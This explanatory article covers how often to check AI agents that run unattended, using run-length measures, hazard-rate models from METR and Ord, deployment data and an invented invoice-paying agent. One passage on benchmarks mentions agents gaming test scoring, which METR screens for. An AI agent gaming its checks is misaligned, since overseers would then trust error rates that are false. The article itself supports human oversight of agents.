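# How much to check an AI agent that runs unattended

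## What an unattended run is and how to measure its length

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to take a series of actions towards a goal. When someone asks it to fix a fault in a program or pay a month's bills, it opens files, runs commands and sends messages until it finishes, gets stuck or somebody stops it. The work can take seconds or more than a day, and for much of that time nobody watches the agent. Anyone who uses an agent, or regulates those who do, has to decide how much to check it. Checks take staff time and money and often delay the work, but the longer an agent goes unchecked, the more harm an earlier error can do. If an agent has the wrong bank account number, for example, payments keep going to that account until somebody notices.

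Constant checking would cancel most of the benefit of having an agent, and no checking makes sense only where errors do little harm. Between those extremes, the right amount of checking depends on how often the agent goes wrong, how much harm an error does while it goes unnoticed, how much time and money a check takes, and how many errors it finds. Most of these quantities are rates, so the first step is to choose whether to measure them per hour or per some other unit.

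### The terms

Suppose a company uses an agent to reconcile supplier invoices with purchase orders and pay them. (The company and all its figures are invented.) Each action the agent takes, usually one call to a tool such as a database or a payment system, is a *step*. In an *independent check*, a person, program or model other than the agent examines its actions or results. For example, the finance manager might compare last night's payments with the invoices. An agent's rereading of its own ledger entries does not count. Tests that an agent wrote for its own code are a borderline case because a program runs them, but they do not count as independent because the agent decided what they would look for. An *unattended run* is the stretch of the agent's work between one independent check and the next, and the *check interval* is the time or number of steps the company allows between checks.

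Suppose the agent pays an invoice twice at one in the morning and the manager finds out at nine. The double payment is an *undetected error* until nine, and the eight hours are the *detection delay*. If the manager notices seven double payments in ten, her check has a *catch rate* of 70%. The agent's *hazard rate* is the chance, per hour or per step, that it makes an error, given that it has made none so far. A transfer to a fraudster is an *irreversible action* if nobody can undo its effects at acceptable cost. A *gate* is a check that the agent must pass before it can carry out an action, and the company may put one in front of transfers. Rules and standards also use the terms *autonomy level*, which is a rank for how much of the deciding and acting people leave to the agent, and *risk tier*, which is a class of deployments that must meet the same set of safeguards.

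Checking an agent is different from checking its work. Before deployment, a developer can estimate the hazard rate under test conditions by running the invoice agent on a thousand old invoices with known answers and counting the mistakes. But only a check during or after a live run can find the errors the agent makes in that run. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of millions of interactions with the company's Claude models, gives another reason why tests before deployment are not enough. How independently an agent works depends on the user and the product as well as on the model, and a laboratory test includes only the model. Accordingly, one of the three indicators in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* concerns how well the company oversees what its agents do on its own systems.

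### Four measures of length

"Long-running" has no settled meaning, and Osmani counts at least three in *Long-running Agents*. Four measures of a run's length are useful for decisions about checking, and each leaves out something that another records.

Clock time is the easiest measure to record, and harm often accumulates by the hour, but clock time is a poor guide to how much the agent did. *My AI coding agents spend most of their time waiting* (Blahunka, 2026) describes a night in which Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, built 11 features for a phone app in 14.6 hours. The model was working for 26% of that time. Tests of the user interface took 33%, as did checks and video recordings in a phone simulator. The night was also not a single unattended run, because a managing agent approved the plan for each feature and two reviewing models examined each change before it went into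 the app. The reviewers raised 127 problems, about 36 of which were real bugs. The coding agent can't have gone much longer than one feature without an independent check, and each feature took between 29 minutes and four hours.

Parallel work distorts clock time in the opposite direction, because an hour counts the same however many agents are working. *One turn of our Claude Code agent used 3.57 billion tokens*, by the developer account rulestack, describes one prompt that kept an agent busy for 23 hours. Its 22 helper agents used 2.34 billion of the job's 3.57 billion tokens, the word fragments in which a model reads and writes.

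A count of steps does not depend on how fast the agent works. Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, computer scientists mostly at the University of Washington, collected roughly 4,300 sessions from their own daily work with coding agents. The sessions contained about 430,000 tool calls, or 100 per session on average, but only about 350,000 model steps. Anyone who sets a limit in steps therefore has to specify whether it counts tool calls or model steps. A single step can also do very little, such as reading an invoice, or a great deal, such as running a script that pays a hundred invoices.

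Skilled-human working time is the time a competent person would need for the same work. The best-known measure based on it is the *time horizon*, the length of task, measured this way, that an agent completes at a stated success rate. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, explains its method in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. For most of its tasks, METR pays skilled people to do the work and records how long they take. It then lets the agent try each task several times and fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to the human time. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

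METR says that the horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, and that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. A two-hour horizon therefore does not mean that the agent can work alone for two hours. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, a study of Claude Code use at outside companies, confuses the two when it turns METR's trend into a forecast of how many hours agents will run. The 50% success rate is also an average over tasks with very different results. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. METR's human testers also came to each task with little context, so someone who knows the system would often have needed less time.

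Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026) gives estimates in human working time for everyday use too. The figures come from OpenAI and three universities and cover individual users of Codex, OpenAI's agent. In the sample, 80.6% of users had at least once delegated a task that would take an experienced person more than 30 minutes, and 25.6% had delegated one that would take more than eight hours. A model estimated these times. Because the percentages count users who did this at least once, such tasks could be a small share of all their requests.

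The last measure is the number of consequential actions, meaning steps that change something outside the agent's workspace and that somebody would have to correct if they were wrong. Examples are payments, emails to suppliers and changes to stored bank details. Irreversible actions are a subset, and a small one in most uses, since Anthropic's February study put them at 0.8% of tool calls. This measure tracks potential damage most closely of the four. However, somebody who knows the business has to list which actions count, and the list will miss errors that cause damage when other people act on them. If the agent gets the month's total wrong in an internal summary and the finance director borrows money based on it, the log may contain no consequential action.

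The four measures diverge as soon as the technology improves. Suppose the invented company's agent handles 50 invoices an hour for eight hours a night. Each invoice takes the agent 12 steps and would take a clerk six minutes. The agent pays nine in ten invoices and leaves the rest for a person. The company then switches to a model that is twice as fast. Later it lets the agent start four subagents to work on separate invoices at the same time, and uses the spare capacity to handle invoices for three sister companies.

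| One night (invented figures) | Original agent | Model twice as fast | Faster model, four subagents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoices | 400 | 400 | 1,600 |
| Clock time | 8 hours | 4 hours | 4 hours |
| Steps | 4,800 | 4,800 | 19,200 |
| Clerk's working time | 40 hours | 40 hours | 160 hours |
| Payments | 360 | 360 | 1,440 |
| Payments in any two hours | 90 | 180 | 720 |

The run now takes half as many hours, but if the manager needs one minute to check a payment, checking the whole night's work takes 24 hours instead of six. Checking every two hours made sense for the original agent, but now eight times as many payments go through between checks.

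The row for the clerk's time shows the volume of work, not its difficulty. METR would count 1,000 one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because many people could share them out. By the same logic, the original night is a six-minute task done 400 times, so its difficulty is six minutes and its volume is 40 hours. A job in which each decision depended on the last, such as tracing a discrepancy through a year of accounts, could have both a difficulty and a volume of 40 hours, and it would be much harder for an agent to get right.

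### How long agents run in practice

Most published figures come from programming, and many of them from Claude Code. In its February study, Anthropic measured how long turns lasted. A turn begins when Claude starts working and ends when Claude finishes or asks a question, or when the user interrupts it. The median turn lasted around 45 seconds and stayed between 40 and 55 seconds over several months. But the 99.9th percentile, the duration that one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

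The rise was smooth and did not jump when new models came out. Anthropic therefore credits users' growing trust, more ambitious tasks and product improvements, as well as the models. After mid-January the figure fell somewhat. Anthropic suggests two causes, both of them guesses: the number of users doubled between January and mid-February, and people returned from holiday hobby projects to more tightly defined work. If they are right, the 99.9th percentile can move by minutes because different people are using the product, even if no individual user changes what they let an agent do.

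Anthropic also concludes that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning that models could handle more autonomy than users give them. It bases this partly on a comparison between METR's time horizon for Claude Opus 4.5, nearly five hours, and a 99.9th percentile turn of about 42 minutes. Anthropic warns that the two are not directly comparable, and the comparison is very weak evidence because an agent that worked seven times as fast as a person would finish a five-hour task in 43 minutes. The company's internal record is better evidence. From August to December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on employees' hardest tasks doubled, while human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

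A turn can be longer or shorter than an unattended run, because a user may approve each command within a turn, or may answer "continue" without reading anything and so join several turns into one run. The turn lengths come only from interactive sessions in Claude Code, which people use overwhelmingly for software. They leave out jobs that a script starts at night with no user present, where the question of checking is most pressing. The study does include tool calls by agents that customers built themselves, some with no human involved, but Anthropic could not link those calls into sessions and so could not time the runs. All the data come from one developer's models.

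In newer figures from Jellyfish Research, from spring 2026, the median run lasted one minute, the 99th percentile 27 minutes and the 99.9th percentile 94 minutes. The median is not very informative, because the formula rounds up and can't produce a value below one minute. The 94 minutes is about twice Anthropic's January figure, but the two come from different groups of users, and Jellyfish counts idle gaps within a run. One of the long runs it examined lasted over three hours because the agent was waiting for an automated build-and-test process to finish. With a new model, Claude Opus 4.7, the longest turns jumped past 150 minutes at first, then settled near 90, within the previous model's range. This fits Anthropic's view that users matter as much as models do.

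Some runs last much longer. In a deliberate stress test described in *Run long horizon tasks with Codex*, Choi (2026) gave OpenAI's agent an empty project and asked it to build a design tool. The agent worked for about 25 hours without interruption and wrote about 30,000 lines of code. This run and the 23-hour job above show what is possible, but the percentiles describe typical runs.

### How supervision changes with experience

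By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action, but users can turn this off. Anthropic found that users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and that this share had passed 40% by 750 sessions. More experienced users also interrupted more often, on around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions.

Anthropic infers that users keep supervising agents as they gain experience, but change how they do it. Beginners approve every action in advance, so they have little reason to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work, monitor it and step in when something goes wrong.

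The data fit that account but don't establish it. An interruption shows that the user was watching at that moment, but in the other 91% of turns the user may or may not have been watching. Only about a third of interruptions (32%) supplied missing technical context or a correction. In 17%, the user stepped in because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and some users interrupted because they had what they needed. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more input anyway, and that the default settings push beginners towards approval. People who found the agent untrustworthy also probably stopped using it before reaching 750 sessions.

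Among customers who build their own agents on Anthropic's models, people were less involved in harder tasks. Some form of human involvement appeared in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones. Anthropic treats both figures as upper bounds because its classifier sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. One explanation for the drop is that nobody can approve hundreds of steps one by one. It helps that Claude Code asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. But the agent chooses when to ask, and it has no reason to ask when it is confidently wrong, so its questions cannot replace an independent check.

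### When there is more output than anyone can read

Replacing approval with monitoring requires people to have attention to spare. Eight months after the autonomy study, *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) described a workforce that had run short of it. By August 2026, the agents that employees ran interactively were working six hours for every hour the employees worked. *The Agent Workforce Kit* (Dominguez, 2026) notes that the ratio in the research teams was 19 to one. It also explains that the March and August figures, which some of the coverage confused, are not part of the same series. Agent hours first overtook human hours in March, but on a broader count that included fully autonomous sessions.

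These hours measure the total volume of work. PyTorchKR's *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean digest of the methods, explains that the researchers added up the hours of all subagents, left out waits of more than 30 minutes, and calculated human hours as headcount times 40 hours a week. Ten subagents that each work for an hour add ten agent hours, so the six-to-one ratio doesn't show how long any single run lasted.

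Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, reports that agents spent 80% of the elapsed time in sessions waiting for a person's input. The researchers also calculated that reading everything the agents wrote, at 250 words a minute, would take non-technical employees about half their working week. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, puts the reading time at 12 hours a week in marketing and communications, 26 in legal and policy, 43 in finance and accounting, and 424 in engineering and research, which is more than the 168 hours in a week.

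Reading time is a rough estimate of checking time. It can be too high, because much of what an agent writes is working notes that nobody needs to see, or too low, because a manager checking a payment has to open the invoice as well as the agent's entry. Even so, people can't check everything by eye in a finance department whose agents produce more than a full week's reading per person, such as the one where the hypothetical invoice agent would work. Anthropic's employees responded by building tools to watch the agents and by having agents review one another. The share of sessions devoted to managing agents in this way rose from 10% to 22%.

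To check whether the unread work was worse, the researchers compared code that agents wrote with code that the same people wrote by hand in the same month and the same part of the codebase. Engineers deleted or reverted both at the same rate. That is mildly reassuring, but the comparison misses errors that nobody has found yet. The study also covers only one company, which sells the agents, and the researchers published no raw data.

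### Which measure to use

Clock time is the right unit for how long an error goes undetected and for any harm that grows by the hour, such as lost interest on money or a website showing wrong prices. An estimate of how likely a run is to contain an error should use the number of steps, or the time a skilled person would need for the longest task that cannot be split, because test results come in those units. Deciding how many people are needed to do the checks requires the total volume of work, in skilled-human hours or items to examine. A limit on damage should be based on the number of consequential actions since the last check.

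A check interval can combine two of these measures, with a check due when either limit is reached. The invented company might require a check after two hours or 100 payments. Its original agent, which makes 90 payments in two hours, would reach the time limit first. The version with four subagents would reach 100 payments in about 17 minutes.

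## Estimate how errors build up during a run

The simplest way to estimate how errors build up is to assume that the agent has the same chance e of making an error at every step and that the steps are independent. Its chance of completing T steps without an error is then (1 − e)^T. Suppose the invented company's invoice agent makes one error in 5,000 steps (e = 0.02%). An invoice takes 12 steps, so the agent handles 99.76% of invoices correctly. But a night's work takes 4,800 steps, so its chance of finishing the night without an error is only 38%.

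The model can also use time instead of steps. If the hazard rate is λ per hour, the chance of a clean run of t hours is exp(−λt). The invoice agent takes 600 steps an hour, so its hazard rate is about 0.12 per hour, and the chance of at least one error reaches 50% after 5.8 hours. The later version, with the faster model and four subagents, takes 4,800 steps an hour. Its hazard rate is 0.96 per hour, and it reaches the same 50% chance after 43 minutes, although its error rate per step is the same. Estimating the rate per step and then converting it to hours is therefore better than estimating it per hour directly.

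The expected number of errors is about one a night for the original agent and four for the later version. This number is more useful than the chance of a clean run when the items don't depend on one another, as with most invoices, because one double payment doesn't spoil the other payments. The chance of a clean run matters more when each step builds on the last, because an early error can ruin all the work that follows.

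### The half-life of an agent

Benchmarks usually give success rates for whole tasks, not error rates per step. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) used the continuous model to convert one to the other. He proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing for every minute a person would need for the task. Its 50% time horizon is then a half-life, measured in human working time.

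In this model, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. Ord explains this by treating a long task as a chain of subtasks, all of which the agent has to get right. The result is the same whether an hour's work is divided into six ten-minute subtasks or sixty one-minute subtasks.

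The model also gives the horizon at any success rate p, which is ln(p)/ln(0.5) times the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon should therefore be about a third of the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in METR's original data, the 80% horizon was 15 minutes and the 50% horizon was 59 minutes, a ratio of about a quarter. Ord considered this close enough given the noise. He found that the exponential curve fitted METR's data about as well as METR's own curve, with one free parameter instead of two, but he compared them informally and called for a proper statistical test.

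METR's curve gives the chance of success on a task of length t as 1/(1 + (t/h)^β), where h is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. For newer models, it differs greatly from Ord's curve, which assumes a constant hazard. In a March review of its modelling choices, METR (2026) estimated a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and the results imply an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes. That is about a tenth of the 50% horizon, whereas under Ord's curve it would be about a third.

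### What a 27-hour horizon implies

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reports METR's latest results. Horizons on METR's largely software-based tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months, compared with every seven months in the data Ord used. Public models now have horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The table converts that figure to horizons at higher success rates, first with a constant hazard and then with METR's type of curve, assuming the same steepness as for Opus 4.6. All times are human working time.

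| Success rate | Constant hazard | METR's type of curve |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 27 hours | 27 hours |
| 80% | 8.7 hours | 2.6 hours |
| 99% | 23 minutes | 43 seconds |
| 99.9% | 2.3 minutes | under 1 second |

The estimate for the invoice agent depends heavily on the choice of curve. A clerk would take six minutes to process an invoice. Under a constant hazard, an agent with a 27-hour horizon would fail on one six-minute task in 390, or about one invoice a night. Under the other curve, it would fail on 3.5% of these tasks, or 14 invoices a night.

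The last two rows are unreliable in both columns. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because doing so would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could change the result. Even the 80% horizon is sensitive to failures on short tasks. The formula predicts near-certain success on these tasks, but models occasionally fail them, which makes the fitted curve shallower along its whole length. When METR counted every attempt at a task of less than 15 minutes as a success, Opus 4.6's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, and its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours.

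The 50% horizons are uncertain too. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the suite that METR (2026) introduced in January took eight hours or more, and by May METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The harder tasks in the November study address that problem, but human completion times are still a source of error. METR treats the average time of the people who completed a task as exact. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried the uncertainty in those times through the whole calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. If that applies to the 27-hour figure, the true value could be anywhere between 12 and 62 hours.

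Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, while METR's own rough correction for noisy task times lowered Opus 4.6's horizon by 25–40%. Even the doubling time could be biased if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, because the times for those tasks would then be too short. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to test this. The trend in horizons is therefore better evidence that agents are improving quickly than a single horizon is of what an agent can do.

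All of this concerns tasks with checkable answers. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the models did worse when METR gave them tasks that call for judgment. METR's staff considered none of the new AI evaluations the models designed useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. An invoice agent does both kinds of work. Matching a total to a purchase order has a checkable answer, but deciding whether to believe a supplier's explanation for a higher price takes judgment.

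### Horizons inside AI companies

Developers' records of their own work show much shorter horizons. The main sources are OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) and Google's model card for Gemini 4 Argon. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares both with an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, which is an extrapolation from METR's trend. It is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, so the internal 80% horizons must be about 12 minutes and nine minutes. (The 26.7 hours is a projection at 80% success. Its closeness to METR's measured 27 hours at 50% is a coincidence.)

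Naam's explanation is that benchmarks favour tasks that a program can mark as right or wrong, while real research is messier. Results at OpenAI also depend heavily on the kind of work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded in 79% of checks on training runs and 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running trained models).

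OpenAI's figures allow a rough test of the two curves. Under a constant hazard, an agent that completes 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks should have an 80% horizon of 35 to 70 minutes. METR's type of curve, with Opus 4.6's steepness, gives nine to 18 minutes. OpenAI's figure is about 12 minutes, which fits the idea that agents fail short tasks more often than a constant hazard would predict. This evidence is only suggestive, because the test assumes that the 46% and the 12 minutes describe the same models doing similar work.

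If so, someone who relies on the half-life will overestimate how much shorter tasks help. Halving the length of a short task halves the chance of failure under a constant hazard, but cuts it by only about a third on the shallower curve.

### Whether the hazard stays constant

One explanation for the shallow curve is that agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on, perhaps because the riskiest decisions come early. Ord had moved to this view by 2026, concluding that agents' hazard rates "systematically decline as the task goes on". Zhao (2026) quotes and disputes this conclusion in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*.

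Zhao objects that METR's curve mixes tasks of different difficulty. Suppose there are 100 long jobs: 50 easy ones with a half-life of 100 hours and 50 hard ones with a half-life of one hour. About 25% of the jobs fail in the first hour. After five hours nearly all the hard jobs have failed, so only about 2% of the remaining jobs fail in the sixth hour. The overall failure rate falls about tenfold even though the hazard in each job stays constant. Ord's 2025 essay mentions this possibility in a footnote. Zhao proves that when the 80% horizon is less than a quarter of the 50% horizon, as it is for Opus 4.6, METR's curve is compatible with a hazard that falls, stays constant or rises within every task.

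There is good evidence that tasks differ in this way. When a model tried the same METR task several times, all its attempts had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the attempts were independent. Zhao takes these percentages from the work behind Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. Fithian also found that 30-minute tasks are barely harder for AI than two-minute tasks, which a constant hazard per human minute cannot explain.

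Researchers can separate the two effects by running the same task repeatedly. An anonymous paper that Zhao discusses did this with METR's data and found that the hazard rises within tasks, the opposite of Ord's later conclusion. But the method assumes that the first steps of a long task are no harder than the same steps in a short one. Zhao tested that assumption in four experiments with two open models, comparing each model's accuracy on the steps shared by a short and a long version of the same problem. Asking for twice as many steps lowered accuracy on the shared steps every time. The largest part of the effect came from the longer lists of data in the prompt.

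The tasks were synthetic and the models few, but the same effect is plausible in practice. If the invented company gives its agent 1,600 invoices at once instead of 400, the agent may make errors at a higher rate from the first invoice. A hazard rate measured on short test batches could therefore be too low for long ones.

### Two studies of longer and longer tasks

A different approach is to test agents on tasks of increasing length. In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) built 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing, divided equally among four lengths. They ran ten open models three times on each task with two different set-ups, for a total of 23,392 attempts. Their averages for the standard set-up don't support their conclusion that success falls faster than the geometric model predicts. The last column of the table applies the model to the average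 for short tasks, assuming each length category has twice as many steps as the one before.

| Task length in human time | Average success | Geometric prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Short (up to 5 minutes) | 76.3% | – |
| Medium (5–30 minutes) | 59.8% | 58% |
| Long (30–120 minutes) | 50.5% | 34% |
| Very long (over 120 minutes) | 52.1% | 11% |

Success falls more slowly than predicted, and it doesn't fall at all from long to very long tasks. Averaging very different models makes the comparison a little unfair, but applying the formula to each model separately and then averaging still predicts only 46% success on long tasks. Eight of the ten models did better on long tasks than the formula predicts. Khanal and colleagues support their claim with two cases, Qwen3 30B on long tasks and Mistral Nemo on medium ones, but Mistral Nemo's 12% on long tasks is above the predicted 8%. The doubling assumption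 also favors their claim, because long tasks take people at least six times as long as short ones.

They suggest that errors come in clusters because an agent that goes wrong tends to stay wrong. But clustering can't explain success rates below the geometric model's prediction. The model already assumes that a single error ruins the task, so later errors can't lower the success rate further. For a given average error rate, clustering makes error-free runs more common, because the errors fall in fewer runs.

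None of this shows that the geometric model is right either, since the longer tasks are different tasks and may be harder in other ways. For one model, GLM-4.5 Air, the share of attempts that ended before the first subtask was complete rose from 1% on short tasks to 25% on very long ones. Those attempts failed before errors had time to build up. Human time is also a poor guide to the number of steps. Document tasks that take a person 45 to 60 minutes needed four to eight tool calls, while software tasks of the same length needed 15 to 25. This may be why, as tasks got longer, the average score with partial credit barely changed for documents, from 0.74 to 0.71, but fell by about half for software, from 0.90 to 0.44. The invoice agent's work is closer to document processing, so a hazard rate from programming benchmarks might be too high for it.

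*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) directly controlled the number of steps, varying it from two to 32. It covers 10,664 runs by nine AI models on four kinds of artificial task, such as keeping track of account balances. The geometric model fit the results better than a straight line or a sudden threshold in 28 of 36 combinations of AI model and task. The task most like an agent's normal work was to follow a hidden chain by looking up one link at a time. Seven of the nine AI models always succeeded with two links, but none of the nine succeeded more than a third of the time with 16.

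Some of those declines look more abrupt than a geometric curve. Qwen2.5-72B succeeded in 100% of attempts with four links, 87% with eight and 13% with 16. A geometric decline that matched the result at eight links would give 76% at 16. Tests on short chains alone would have given no warning of this drop. The models tested, which include GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, are now old, so the shape of the decline is more informative than its speed. Mittal's projections for well-known benchmarks are best ignored, because they give 42% success over eight steps for an agent that gets each step right 61% of the time, when 0.61^8 is about 2%.

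Mittal also reports that the hazard rises during a run, citing a fall in average accuracy per step from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third. But the hazard is only the risk of a first error, and this average includes steps agents took after going wrong. If an agent records a wrong balance at step five, its balance at step ten will probably be wrong too, even if it makes no new mistake. The fall in accuracy could therefore come from early errors that carried forward.

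The evidence does not settle whether the hazard rises or falls within a run. A constant rate is still a reasonable starting point for planning if the company measures the rate on its own work, separately for each type of job, and in runs as long as those it wants to allow.

### What happens after the first error

The half-life model leaves out how an agent behaves after it makes a mistake. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha et al., 2025) studied this with simple tasks that supplied the plan and the necessary facts, so the model only had to carry out the steps. Models made more mistakes when the conversation already contained their own earlier mistakes. Planting errors in the history confirmed this, as later accuracy dropped. Using a larger model did not solve the problem, but letting the model reason before answering reduced it.

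This effect doesn't change the chance of a clean run, but it raises the number of errors in a run that has gone wrong. An invoice agent that misreads one supplier's bank details might copy the mistake into the next ten payments. The average of one error a night could then come from many clean nights and a few with many errors.

Agents can also notice and repair their mistakes. If an agent makes a slip once in 500 steps but repairs nine slips in ten before they matter, it leaves one error in 5,000 steps, and its half-life is ten times as long. The long horizons of current agents suggest that they repair many of their mistakes. Suppose a 27-hour task takes 1,000 steps. An agent that never repaired anything would have to slip on fewer than one step in 1,400 to succeed half the time. More likely, the agent often runs a command that fails, reads the error message and tries something else.

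Ord saw the reverse in 2025. A constant hazard fit the agents' results well, which suggested to him that agents were poor at recovering from mistakes. People seemed to be better at it. In METR's data, human success fell to 50% at about an hour and a half but was still above 20% at 12 hours. Ord calculated that a constant hazard would predict 6.25% at 12 hours, but 12 hours is eight half-lives, which leaves only 0.4%, so the contrast is stronger than he thought. However, he noted that the human data combine people of different ability, which would flatten the curve even if nobody corrected a mistake.

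To repair an error, an agent needs a signal that something is wrong. A programming agent gets one when a test fails. Part of Opus 4.6's long horizon came from a few public optimisation tasks, where an agent can measure its result and try again. Without the public tasks, METR found a 50% horizon of about seven hours instead of 12. An agent that pays the wrong supplier gets no error message, because the bank accepts the payment. Notes do not replace such a signal. Khanal and colleagues gave ten models a scratchpad for recording observations, and it did not improve any model's scores on the longer tasks.

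Some apparent recoveries also happen because a person stepped in. At OpenAI, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. An agent with a good record under supervision may therefore do worse when it runs unattended.

### How to estimate the hazard rate from logs

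A company can measure its own agent's errors instead of relying on benchmarks. A log records what the agent did but not whether the work was correct, so someone has to check a sample against the original documents. The procedure has six steps.

1. Decide what counts as an error. Leave out slips that the agent repaired itself and actions that other software blocked, and count these separately.
2. Choose finished runs at random from each type of job, including runs that nobody complained about. If the sample contains only known problems, the estimate will be far too high.
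3. Have someone independent check every action in those runs, and record the step at which each error happened.
4. For jobs in which each step depends on the last, record the number of steps up to and including the first error. If a run has no error, record its full length. Then divide the number of first errors by the total number of steps recorded. For separate items such as invoices, divide all the errors by all the steps.
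5. Divide the result by the catch rate of the person who did the checking, because that person will have missed some errors too.
6. Compare early steps with late ones, and short runs with long ones. Repeat the whole exercise after any change to the model, the instructions, the tools or the size of the batches.

Suppose a clerk at the invented company rechecks 2,500 invoices, or 30,000 steps, and finds six errors. At a minute per invoice, this takes about 42 hours. The estimated error rate is 0.02% per step, or about one error a night. Because the clerk found only six errors, the estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.35 to 2.1 errors a night. If the clerk catches only 70% of errors, the central estimate rises to 1.4 a night. Finding no errors in the sample would not prove that the rate is zero. The later section on testing covers how many clean runs count as proof.

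The calculation at step 4 has to include runs without errors, because dropping them would make the agent look much worse than it is. Statisticians call these runs *censored*, because they ended before any error happened. A Kaplan–Meier curve, the standard tool for such data, shows the share of runs still free of errors after each step. To find out what affects the risk of an error, an analyst can fit a logistic regression in which each step is one observation and the outcome is whether the first error happened there. The explanatory variables can include the step's position, the type of invoice and the version of the model. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) applies both methods to agents' logs, but it measures the time until the agent decides to end the episode with a claim, rather than the time until an error.

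Six errors are far too few to show whether the chance of an error changes during the night. Even with hundreds, late errors might only mean that the difficult invoices tend to come last. The company can test this by running one past batch several times, with the invoices in a different order each time, in a copy of the system that can't send money. If the same invoices cause errors wherever they appear in the order, they need more checking. If the errors still come mostly near the end, the runs are too long.

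### Why a benchmark failure rate is not a rate of undetected errors

A published failure rate is a poor substitute for this work because most benchmark failures are easy to see. The agent gives up, runs out of time or produces something that doesn't work. In Mittal's study, 21% of runs contained output that the program could not interpret as an action. Khanal and colleagues stopped any attempt in which the agent repeated the same call three times within six steps. In a company, problems like these would stop the run or trigger an alert, and the main harm would be delay.

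The hypothetical agent leaves one in ten invoices for a person. A benchmark that requires the agent to finish every invoice would count those as failures, giving a failure rate of at least 10%. An error that nobody has noticed remains in 0.24% of invoices, which is about one-fortieth of 10%.

A benchmark can also miss errors. Khanal and colleagues acknowledge that a program may pass their tests without being correct. METR uses software and human reviewers to look for runs in which the agent gamed the scoring, and rescores them where necessary. A company that relies on automatic tests alone would record such runs as successes, even though they are the ones that need an independent check. The failure rate is therefore not a reliable measure of how many errors go undetected.

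## Work out what an undetected error costs

A company can use the hazard rate to predict how many errors a run will contain. To decide how much to check, it also needs to estimate what each error will cost, which depends on the kind of error and how long it goes unnoticed.

Two errors by the invented company's invoice agent show how much the cost of an error can vary. In the first, the agent adopts a wrong matching rule, such as accepting any invoice within 10% of the purchase order, and overpays a little on many invoices. This costs $400 for each hour it goes unnoticed. In the second, the agent sends a payment to the wrong account and the company loses $20,000 at once. Both figures are invented.

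### Three shapes of harm

The matching rule costs money at a steady rate until someone finds it. If it costs c dollars an hour and the detection delay is d hours, counting only hours when the agent is running, the loss is c × d. At $400 an hour, an eight-hour night costs $3,200. The hourly cost rises with the agent's speed. The original agent makes 45 payments an hour, but the version with four subagents makes 360, so the same rule would cost $3,200 an hour.

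Harm compounds when later work builds on the error. If correcting the error costs L₀ at first and the cost doubles every D hours, the loss after d hours is L₀ × 2^(d/D). Suppose the agent books an invoice under the wrong account code, and looks up past entries whenever it is unsure how to book a new one. It can then copy the wrong code into new entries, and later copy from those too. In the table below, the first correction costs $100 and the number of wrong entries doubles every night. The doubling eventually stops because the company has a limited number of invoices.

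The payment to the wrong account loses a fixed sum F, however long the error goes undetected, and no later check can recover the money.

| Running time until discovery (invented figures) | Wrong matching rule | Wrong code, copied | Wrong account |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | $800 | $119 | $20,000 |
| 8 hours (one night) | $3,200 | $200 | $20,000 |
| 24 hours (three nights) | $9,600 | $800 | $20,000 |
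| 72 hours (nine nights) | $28,800 | $51,200 | $20,000 |

The copied code costs the least of the three errors for the first week and the most after nine nights. Finding errors after 36 hours instead of 72 would halve the loss from the matching rule, cut the loss from the copied code by 96%, and save nothing on the wrong payment.

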